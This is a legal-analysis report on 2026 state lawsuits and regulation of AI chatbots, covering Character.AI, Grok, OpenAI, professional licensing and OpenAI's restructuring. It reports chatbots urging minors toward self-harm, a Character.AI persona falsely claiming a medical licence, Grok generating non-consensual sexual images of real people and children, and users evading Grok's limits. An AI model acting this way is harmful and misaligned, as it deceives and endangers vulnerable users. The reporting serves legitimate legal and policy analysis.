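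On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). He sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In the Kentucky complaint, Coleman alleges that they presented the app as safe for children while its chatbots encouraged suicide and self-harm and drew minors into sexual conversations. He brought five counts:

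- unfair and deceptive practices under the state's UDAP law
- unfair collection and use of children's data, under the same law
- violation of Kentucky's new consumer data privacy act
- violation of older privacy statutes and the state constitution
- unjust enrichment, a common-law claim to profits that a company should not keep.

Coleman wants a permanent injunction, $2,000 for each wilful violation of the UDAP law, and the profits. He calls Character.AI "defective and unreasonably dangerous", the language of product liability, but brought no product liability count. He therefore doesn't have to prove that an app is legally a product, but he must show that the alleged defects violate a UDAP law that defines "unfair" as unconscionable, usually a demanding standard.

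The claim under the new privacy act may be premature. The act had taken effect only on 1 January, and it normally gives a company 30 days after written notice to fix a violation.

The founders' words may help him prove wilfulness. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that Google chose not to release. Asked about that decision in 2023, Shazeer said large companies had concerns about "launching products that can say anything". He said his plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

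Coleman first filed the complaint with redactions because the company had given his office documents in confidence. In October 2026 he filed an unredacted version, which describes chatbots that advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Reuters). *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story, says the state does not give every user's age and alleges only that at least some were children. The company will probably press that point, since the state's case is mostly about minors.

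Days after that filing, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company hopes to sell itself and will close the platform if it can't (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). It owes more than $50 million, and Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

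Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but not a state's action to enforce its regulatory laws. Kentucky can still seek an injunction and ask the court to set a penalty, but it has to collect the penalty alongside the other creditors, and there may not be much money left for them. The pause does not automatically cover the founders, so the claims against them could be worth more than the claims against the company. An injunction against Character Technologies might not bind a buyer that takes only its assets.

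No ruling on Kentucky's claims had become public by early December 2026. In February, another Kentucky judge refused to dismiss Coleman's similar case against TikTok (Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*), but that order does not bind the judge in the Character.AI case.

### The sexual images from Grok

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. Users quickly found they could upload an ordinary photo of someone and get back a realistic sexual image of that person. The campaign group CCDH estimated that in eight days Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, the social network under the same ownership, including 23,000 of children. Both figures appear in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

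California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and soon afterwards sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which is a demand rather than a court order. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company. They acknowledged that other AI tools had similar problems and that "bad actors" were involved, but argued that xAI had designed Grok's explicit content as "a feature, not a bug" (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). xAI had already added some limits, and the coalition wanted assurances that these would last and that the company would honour requests to remove nonconsensual sexual images (the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Since May 2026 the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images on request.

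Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, seeking penalties and an injunction (the city's complaint). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts, naming X and SpaceX as defendants. SpaceX owns X and xAI, and has renamed the latter SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Virginia alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity. In its published system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. The state also alleges that in January the companies falsely described new limits on editing photos of real people, because users could still get round them through Grok's separate app and website. It is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, an injunction and the companies'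 gains (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety, failing to disclose known risks and engaging in "unconscionable" practices (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). xAI blames users who deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and says it tightened its protections promptly.

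By early December no settlement or court order in these matters had become public, and neither had any suit by California over Grok.

### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. Under the statute, courts may not treat a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. A company that relies on this has to show three things:

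1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes nearly every website and app.
2. The claim would hold it responsible as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

Under Section 230, if a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum. This protection also applies when a state sues, because the statute bars liability under any inconsistent state law.

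Chatbot companies will have the most trouble meeting the third requirement. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The same words can therefore have two providers, and Section 230 does not protect a company for words it helped create.

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website that matched people looking for housing required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and let others search by the answers. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for this allegedly discriminatory information, because the site had helped develop it. But Section 230 did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box. Under *Roommates*, a company loses Section 230 protection for content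 if it materially contributed to whatever makes that content unlawful.

Character.AI's model composes replies that no other person wrote. The company trained the model and decided how it should behave, so the company seems at least partly responsible for them. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry or polemics would fall outside Section 230, because writing them goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content. His remark was not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it does not cover chatbots, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

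### The case for protecting chatbots under Section 230

The companies can reply that a chatbot produces nothing until a user asks. With Grok, the user chose the victim, uploaded the photo and requested the result. *Roommates* supports this argument, because the court said a company does not develop unlawful content merely by offering a neutral tool that someone misuses.

They can also argue that a model's output derives from text and pictures other people made. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that Google's automatic preview of a web page had run together text from two court cases, so that his name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that Section 230 protected Google. A language model also processes other people's words automatically, although in a far more complicated way.

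This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a source. Google's preview was misleading, but all of its words came from the page. A chatbot that urges an unhappy user to starve usually is not repeating a passage that anyone else wrote to that user. It learned English from other people's writing, but that does not mean those people wrote its advice, just as the writers a novelist has read did not write her novel.

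The argument about prompts is stronger, particularly for images, but the words "in part" limit it. A Grok user may be responsible for an image without being its only creator, since Grok drew the body that was not in the photo. Virginia's allegations about the system prompt and spicy mode also bear on whether Grok was a neutral tool. If xAI told the model to read requests generously and advertised nudity, it did more than supply software that some people abused.

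Section 230 may protect some parts of a service but not others. Kentucky alleges that both the company and its users created Character.AI's characters. Section 230 could protect the company for a character description that a user wrote, but not for the replies the model then generates. X has a conventional defence for images that users repost, and a complaint that it was slow to remove them resembles the claims Section 230 typically blocks. Its defence is weaker for images that Grok posted. X might argue that these came from xAI, a separate company, but the states are suing the businesses together and will probably argue that they acted as one.

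### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Congress could change Section 230, which is a statute, but the First Amendment defence is harder to remove. The First Amendment protects original speech as well as republished speech, so a company can argue that a chatbot's words are the company's own without giving up that defence.

The companies start from cases about other new media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to children. Conversation with a fictional character looks similar to a video game. The Court has also long recognised a right to receive information, which belongs to users whether or not the chatbot has any rights.

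The states can answer that speech requires somebody who means to say something. Nobody at Character Technologies chose or even saw the sentence a chatbot sent, whereas writers choose a game's dialogue. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if the platform left those choices to an AI system. A developer would reply that it expresses itself through training, such as by teaching a model to be polite or to refuse certain requests. That is plausible for traits the developer chose, but much less so for replies the developer calls malfunctions.

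Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company asked a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualified. Most of Garcia's claims went forward, including one under Florida's UDAP law.

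In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open whether chatbots have free speech rights until she had more evidence, though the case is often described as a ruling that they have none. Other courts do not have to follow her decision. The company did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so she did not rule on that defence. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal could resolve the free speech question.

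### False claims by the company, and content from the chatbot

Even if output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect all speech equally. States may punish false or misleading commercial speech (roughly, what a company says to sell something), such as a false claim that an app is safe for teenagers. But a law or court order that restricts speech because of its subject or message usually has to meet strict scrutiny, a test governments rarely pass.

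It matters whether the company or its chatbot made the statement. If xAI announces that Grok no longer edits photos of real people in a certain way, a state can check whether that is true. By contrast, in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which concerned a chatbot's mistaken answer, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users that its answers could be wrong. Those warnings would do little to excuse a company's false advertisement about its safety testing.

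The Supreme Court has also excluded sexual images of real children from First Amendment protection since 1982. It struck down a ban on purely computer-generated sexual images of children in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), but did not decide whether altered photos of real children are protected. Federal appeals courts have since refused to protect those altered images, including in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), because they injure an identifiable child. That reasoning closely fits Grok's edits of children's photos.

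The law on fake sexual images of adults is less settled. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, mainly because those laws protect privacy. A fake picture reveals no private fact, though it can humiliate the person just as much. The states also use "sexualised" to cover more than nudity, and a picture of an adult in a bikini may be legal even if it is cruel. xAI could contest many of the 3 million images on that ground.

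### Suing over design

Private plaintiffs and states try to avoid both defences by suing over how a company designed its product. The model for this is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat let users add their current speed to a photo, and two teenage boys and a young man died in a car that had been travelling at over 100 miles an hour. Their parents argued that the feature encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed despite Section 230, because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product and would have had the same claim even if nobody had posted a photo.

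Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, where the surviving product claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. Coleman follows this approach in his complaint, objecting to missing parental controls, weak age checks and human-like behaviour that children may mistake for friendship.

Companies call this relabelling, and sometimes they are right. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of students murdered in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of violent games, films and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky held that the ideas and images in them were not products under Kentucky law. Calling a chatbot's design defective will therefore not help Coleman if the alleged defect is that the chatbot said something terrible.

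A state can defend a claim fairly well if the company could comply without changing the chatbot's replies, for example by adding an age check, a time limit or an alert to parents. The Supreme Court made such claims easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. A claim that the chatbot should be less affectionate is harder to separate from its words. A court order to stop the chatbot from expressing fondness would regulate what it may say, and the company could object to the order even if the state had won on liability.

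### OpenAI's arguments in the Florida State University cases

Victims and relatives have sued OpenAI in federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which is also part of Florida's own case. They include the widow of a man who died and a Pennsylvania woman who was injured. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reported the injured woman's suit in October. OpenAI has asked for three of the suits to be dismissed, relying partly on its argument about the criminal use of factual information.

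Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. If a library book on firearms contains the same facts as ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI can argue that it should be no more liable than the book's publisher.

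The plaintiffs can respond that ChatGPT, unlike a book, answers one person and can take account of what that person has already said. If the suspect revealed a plan during the conversation, the claim would be about helping someone who had disclosed an intention to kill, rather than about publishing facts. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives them some support, because a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a contract-killing manual that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals, and nobody has shown that OpenAI had any such intent.

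The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) may help OpenAI. In that case, a divided New York appeals court relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment to throw out suits against social media companies over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. But the Buffalo gunman had read posts by other users, so the case does not settle who counts as the provider of ChatGPT's answers under Section 230.

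No decision on OpenAI's motion had become public by early December 2026. A ruling either way would not bind the Florida state judge hearing the attorney general's case, but both sides in that case would cite it. The state has one advantage over the victims, because its deception claims do not require proof that ChatGPT caused the shooting.

### Which state claims are safest

*Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) suggests that misrepresentation claims are more likely to survive Section 230 than product liability claims. Yolo, an app for anonymous messages, had told users that it would unmask and ban bullies, but allegedly almost never did. A teenager who received abusive messages through it killed himself. A federal appeals court let his family's misrepresentation claims proceed because they held the company to its own promise. It ruled that Section 230 barred the product liability claims, which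 blamed the app for allowing anonymous abuse. The court covers Oregon and California, but state judges there can disagree with it on federal law.

The ratings in this table are based on the same reasoning and show how well each defence would work against the main claims chatbot companies face. They are estimates, since few courts have decided these questions.

| What the state objects to | Section 230 defence | First Amendment defence |
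|---|---|---|
| False statements about safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Collecting children's data without consent | Weak | Weak |
| Edited sexual images of real children | Weak to moderate | Very weak |
| No age checks or parental controls | Moderate | Moderate |
| Flattery and a human-like manner | Weak to moderate | Moderate to strong |
| Harmful advice or facts in a conversation | Weak to moderate | Strong |

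The data claims are nearly as safe from these defences as the deception claims because they concern what the company takes from users, not what the chatbot tells them. The federal children's privacy law is a bigger threat to them than either defence, at least for children under 13. Claims about harmful conversations, including many of the worst incidents in Kentucky's complaint, are the most exposed to the First Amendment. They could still succeed, because courts may decide that the output is not speech, or that encouraging a particular child to commit suicide is not protected. Chatbots that pose as doctors raise a separate issue, since states have long licensed professionals whose work is largely talking.

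Virginia's and Oregon's claims fit this pattern. Both states' consumer laws leave little room to challenge a practice simply as unfair, so their attorneys general had reason to focus on what the companies said about Grok. Federal law is least likely to block claims of that kind.

Even a successful deception claim may change little, because an order against false advertising does not by itself make a chatbot safer. If xAI stopped describing its safeguards, Virginia would need another legal basis for requiring better ones.

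## Chatbots that act as doctors: professional licensing law

Every state decides who may practise medicine and law, and who may call themselves a psychologist. Under these licensing laws, a state can bring a claim against a chatbot company regardless of how the company advertised its product. Pennsylvania did so in May 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *Pennsylvania Charges Character.AI with Unlicensed Practice of Medicine*, calls it the first such claim by state regulators against a chatbot developer.

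### How an unlicensed-practice statute works

Licensing statutes usually contain two prohibitions. One reserves certain acts, such as diagnosing a patient or representing a client in court, for licence holders. The other protects a title, so that someone who falsely claims to be a physician breaks the law even if she never treats anybody. In New York, practising medicine without a licence is a felony, while falsely using a professional title is a misdemeanour.

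In most professions, a licensing board enforces these rules. It can ask a court for an injunction, and in many states it can also fine unlicensed people directly. Prosecutors bring the criminal cases. For lawyers, the state's highest court usually has final authority, often with help from the bar. The fines are small for a technology company. California's maximum fine for practising medicine without a licence is $10,000, though a court can also jail the offender.

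The injunction is the more serious threat, and a board can get one without much of the proof that other claims require. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the board need not show that "any person is individually injured", whereas the federal unfairness test requires substantial injury to consumers.

Therapy is harder to police with the older statutes because, although "psychologist" is a protected title, in many states anyone can offer support as a coach or companion. Some legislatures have therefore written rules specifically for AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In Illinois, the licensing department can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation.

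### Pennsylvania's action against Character Technologies

Pennsylvania had no AI statute of this kind and sued under its Medical Practice Act. The plaintiff is the State Board of Medicine, part of the Department of State, which answers to Governor Josh Shapiro, not the attorney general. Since February, a department task force had been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a single conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him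 for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London and seven years in practice. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there and gave a false licence number. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

In its one-count complaint, the state accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a licensed doctor. The state does not allege that anyone received harmful treatment or relied on Emilie's advice. It seeks a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order but no damages, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026).

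The state relies on both kinds of prohibition. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to "purport" to practise it or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so. Proving that a chatbot claimed to be a doctor is easier than proving that it practised medicine. The Associated Press' *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the case could raise the question of whether AI can practise medicine or only repeats material from the internet. A court could avoid that question by ruling only on the false claim to a licence.

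A chatbot is not a legal person, so the state has to treat its words as the company's. Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes help the state because they generally count a corporation as a person. But the company can argue that it never held itself out as a doctor and that a user created the chatbot Emilie.

Character Technologies says its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows an interaction is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be useful against a patient suing for damages, but much less useful against a board that need not prove reliance or injury.

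The defence is stronger if the company argues that fiction is not "holding forth" at all. An actor who plays a surgeon on television does not need a licence, and neither should a character in a role-playing app. The state can answer that a television surgeon does not ask viewers about their symptoms or offer to assess them. The licence number is the most damaging fact for the company, because a user who asks for one may be trying to find out whether the doctor is real. Still, the investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot, and a judge may want evidence that ordinary users were confused.

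The company could also invoke Section 230, as a lawyer quoted by TechTarget predicted. That defence is weak for the fake licence number because the company's own model generated it.

*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on other services, namely Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when a reporter asked. In some tests the reporter had written the description that made the chatbot a doctor. A user who does that is hardly deceived about whom he is talking to, so the state has a stronger case over ready-made characters such as Emilie.

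Compliance would also be difficult. Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, and a filter that blocks the word "doctor" in descriptions would miss a character that claims a medical degree only when someone asks. An effective order would probably have to cover the model's responses in conversation, regardless of the character's name.

### The case during the bankruptcy

The court extended the company's deadline for responding to 1 September, according to a July report by Troutman Pepper Locke. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. No ruling on the injunction had become public by early December 2026.

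The bankruptcy stops neither Pennsylvania's case nor Kentucky's, but the company is selling the product. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of the sale approval hearing as 7 and 8 December.

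Anticipating this, a coalition of attorneys general cited the Pennsylvania case in a notice to the bankruptcy court on 14 October and asked that any buyer remove characters that hold themselves out as doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy. The notice reserves the states' right to object to a sale but does not bind a buyer.

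If the court approves the sale without that condition, Pennsylvania may have to add the new owner to its case or sue it separately. That should not be very hard, because a buyer that kept Emilie running would be committing its own violation, and the board could use nearly the same complaint.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has instead used its control over licensing to let AI do work that the law would otherwise reserve for clinicians. In its first prescribing pilot, AI from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The patient already has a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician chose, so the AI mainly has to decide whether continuing the drug is safe.

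A second pilot began on 5 October 2026 and goes further. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes an AI from Nolla Health that can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
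|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets the state waive or soften a rule for a limited trial through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". A company applies to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates the agreement with the agency that enforces the rule. The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the likely benefits may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. The agreement sets limits on use and requires safeguards, and every rule it does not expressly change still applies.

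Utah has promised one company not to enforce certain licensing rules while the company meets the agreement's conditions, but it has not given the AI a medical licence. Another company offering the same service without an agreement would risk the kind of action Pennsylvania brought.

A state also cannot waive federal law. The federal drug statute allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". For Nolla's first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription, so the requirement is easy to meet. After that, Utah has to argue that its agreement makes the arrangement lawful, or that a physician is still the prescriber even though nobody reviews most of the decisions beforehand. Federal law lets states decide who is licensed, which helps Utah, but a promise not to enforce a licensing rule is not obviously a licence.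 A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it.

The staged review suits acne treatment because a physician can check each decision and a mistake with a cream is rarely dangerous. It would be less reassuring for a drug whose rare side effects might not appear in the first 500 patients.

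### Medical information and medical practice

When people ask ChatGPT about their health, it usually explains a disease or suggests what might be causing a symptom, without claiming to hold a medical licence. It often reminds them to see a doctor. Pennsylvania's complaint offers little guidance on whether such answers count as practising medicine, because Emilie claimed to be a doctor.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in the legal profession. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court allowed a man who was not a lawyer to sell a book, with forms, on how to avoid probate, because he had given general instructions to the public and had not advised any particular reader. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled against a company for practising law through its software. The company's website used a debtor's answers to complete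 his bankruptcy papers, including choosing which legal exemptions to claim.

A chatbot that explains how antidepressants work resembles Dacey's book. One that asks about a user's symptoms and recommends a drug and a dose looks more like the bankruptcy website, even if it never claims a professional title. But the website's owner had also advertised the site's legal expertise, while OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT tells users it is not a doctor.

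The First Amendment limits how far a state can apply licensing law to speech, since the Supreme Court refused in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. A state can forbid false claims to hold a licence much more easily than it can forbid accurate advice from an unlicensed source.

Boards also have a practical reason to hesitate. If answering a question about symptoms required a licence, many health websites would be illegal too, and people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose a source of help. However, chatbots' answers can do serious harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His case is a private injury suit, and no licensing board is known to have acted against a frontier developer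 over medical information.

Arizona's October suit uses the same idea under the state's consumer fraud statute, treating OpenAI's unlicensed advice as an unfair practice. The attorney general can therefore seek penalties without persuading a medical board to bring the case, but has to prove consumer harm, which licensing law does not require.

### The company that built the product and the company that trained the model

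Character Technologies offered the app to the public and, according to Pennsylvania's complaint, ran it on its own language model. The state therefore did not need to say whether the company was liable as the app's provider or as the model's developer. But the alleged violation took place in a conversation with a user, and the state does not suggest in its complaint that training the model was unlawful.

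OpenAI is in a similar position with ChatGPT, because it both trains the model and runs the chatbot. If ChatGPT told a Pennsylvanian that it held a medical licence, the board could make much the same argument, though OpenAI would have a stronger defence if the claim was a rare malfunction rather than the advertised purpose of a character.

Regulators would find it harder to reach a developer whose model powers another company's doctor app, because the app's owner chose the character and dealt with the patient. A medical board could try to show that the developer aided unlicensed practice, which California's medical statute also punishes, but aiding an offence usually requires knowing about it. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses can plausibly say it did not know what one of them was doing, at least until a regulator notifies it. When a licensed doctor uses the tool, there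 may be no unlicensed practice. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose summaries went to hospital staff, rested on the company's claims about the product's accuracy.

Legislatures can change who is responsible. Since January 2026, a California law has let the state's health licensing boards enforce their rules on professional titles against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that implies its advice comes from a licensed person. "Develops" might cover a frontier developer, but it more naturally describes whoever built the doctor chatbot.

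States can also decide what legal effect a disclaimer has. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that a program for writing wills and other documents amounted to practising law. The legislature quickly exempted such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer. A New York bill would instead prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a machine, and would set penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Dechert reported that the state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and that it then went to the Assembly. Because the bill regulates operators, it probably would not cover a company that only supplied the underlying model.

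### Why training a model needs no licence

Professional licensing laws regulate services that one person provides to another. A board checks an applicant's education, exam results and character, and can take the licence away if the holder mistreats a client. A company training a model has no patient or client, and its researchers don't have to hold a degree or pass an exam. The board can act if the model later gives medical advice, but it has no authority over the training.

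Engineering comes closest, since states license engineers to protect the public from unsafe designs. But many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, which would cover most staff at an AI company. Software engineering has also barely existed as a licensed specialty, and the national body that writes the engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because few people took it.

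A legislature that wanted to license model development would have to create a new reserved act, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The licence would go to a company instead of a person, as licences for hospitals and drug wholesalers already do. The law would also need a penalty for training without a licence and an agency with the technical staff to judge applications. A lighter version would only require developers to register, much as insurance regulators are considering for firms that supply models to insurers.

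The standard for granting the licence would be the hardest part to write. Medicine has accredited schools and national exams, and most doctors agree on what a competent doctor should know. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a company can safely train a model more capable than any before it. The state would also have to choose where the rule applies. Companies could avoid a licence that covered only training in the state by moving the work elsewhere. A licence to sell models to residents would be harder to avoid, but it wouldn't cover a model that the company never releases.

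## OpenAI's restructuring: control over charities and corporations

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have helped decide who at OpenAI can stop the release of an AI model, although no state licenses the training of such models. They had this influence because they supervise charities, and OpenAI was founded as a charitable nonprofit in 2015. When it tried to reorganise as a more conventional business in 2024, it had to deal with them.

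### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity must spend its money on the purpose in its founding documents. It has no shareholders to complain when its directors misuse that money, and the people it exists to help are often too many, or too vaguely defined, to sue. The attorney general therefore enforces the purpose for them. Donors and members of the public usually cannot bring such a case, so if the attorney general does nothing, the directors may never have to answer for the misuse.

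Courts can read a charity's purpose strictly. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles nonprofit wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on neighbourhood clinics. A California appeals court refused to allow it, because the nonprofit's founding documents committed its assets to running a hospital.

OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI smarter than people in general, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware had authority because OpenAI incorporated there. California's charity statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI is headquartered in San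 Francisco.

### What OpenAI proposed and what the states could have done

From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that limited how much investors could earn. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over that arm and turn it into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it must pursue. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

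In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But the company had announced ten days earlier that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change of plan to pressure from the two attorneys general.

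Neither attorney general could simply veto the deal. California requires its attorney general's written approval when a charity formed under California law becomes a business, but OpenAI's nonprofit was formed in Delaware and was going to remain a charity. The two offices could instead have sued to block the deal as a misuse of charitable assets, or to make OpenAI pay the charity more for what the charity was giving up.

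LAist reports that more than 60 California nonprofits wanted the state to go further and make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. They pointed to Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that became a for-profit company in the 1990s. State regulators made it put about $3 billion into two new foundations.

A lawsuit would have been risky for both sides. OpenAI could have argued that a charity unable to raise enough money to build AGI would do little for its mission, and courts give directors considerable discretion over such judgments. But a pending case would have worried the investors OpenAI needed, so the company had good reason to negotiate.

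California signed its agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. In return, the states let OpenAI remove the limit on investors' profits, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out.

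### The safety terms

The two sets of terms overlap but are not identical. This table compares Delaware's announcement with the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission | The same, through a clause in the company's charter |
| The nonprofit's safety committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | The same, plus an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions |
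| Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board | At least two within a year, including the committee's chair | The chair and, within a year, one other "current" director |
| Notice to the attorney general | Before significant changes in corporate governance | Before material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days before certain changes to control, mission or headquarters |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | None announced | Quarterly with company leaders, twice a year with members of the nonprofit's board |

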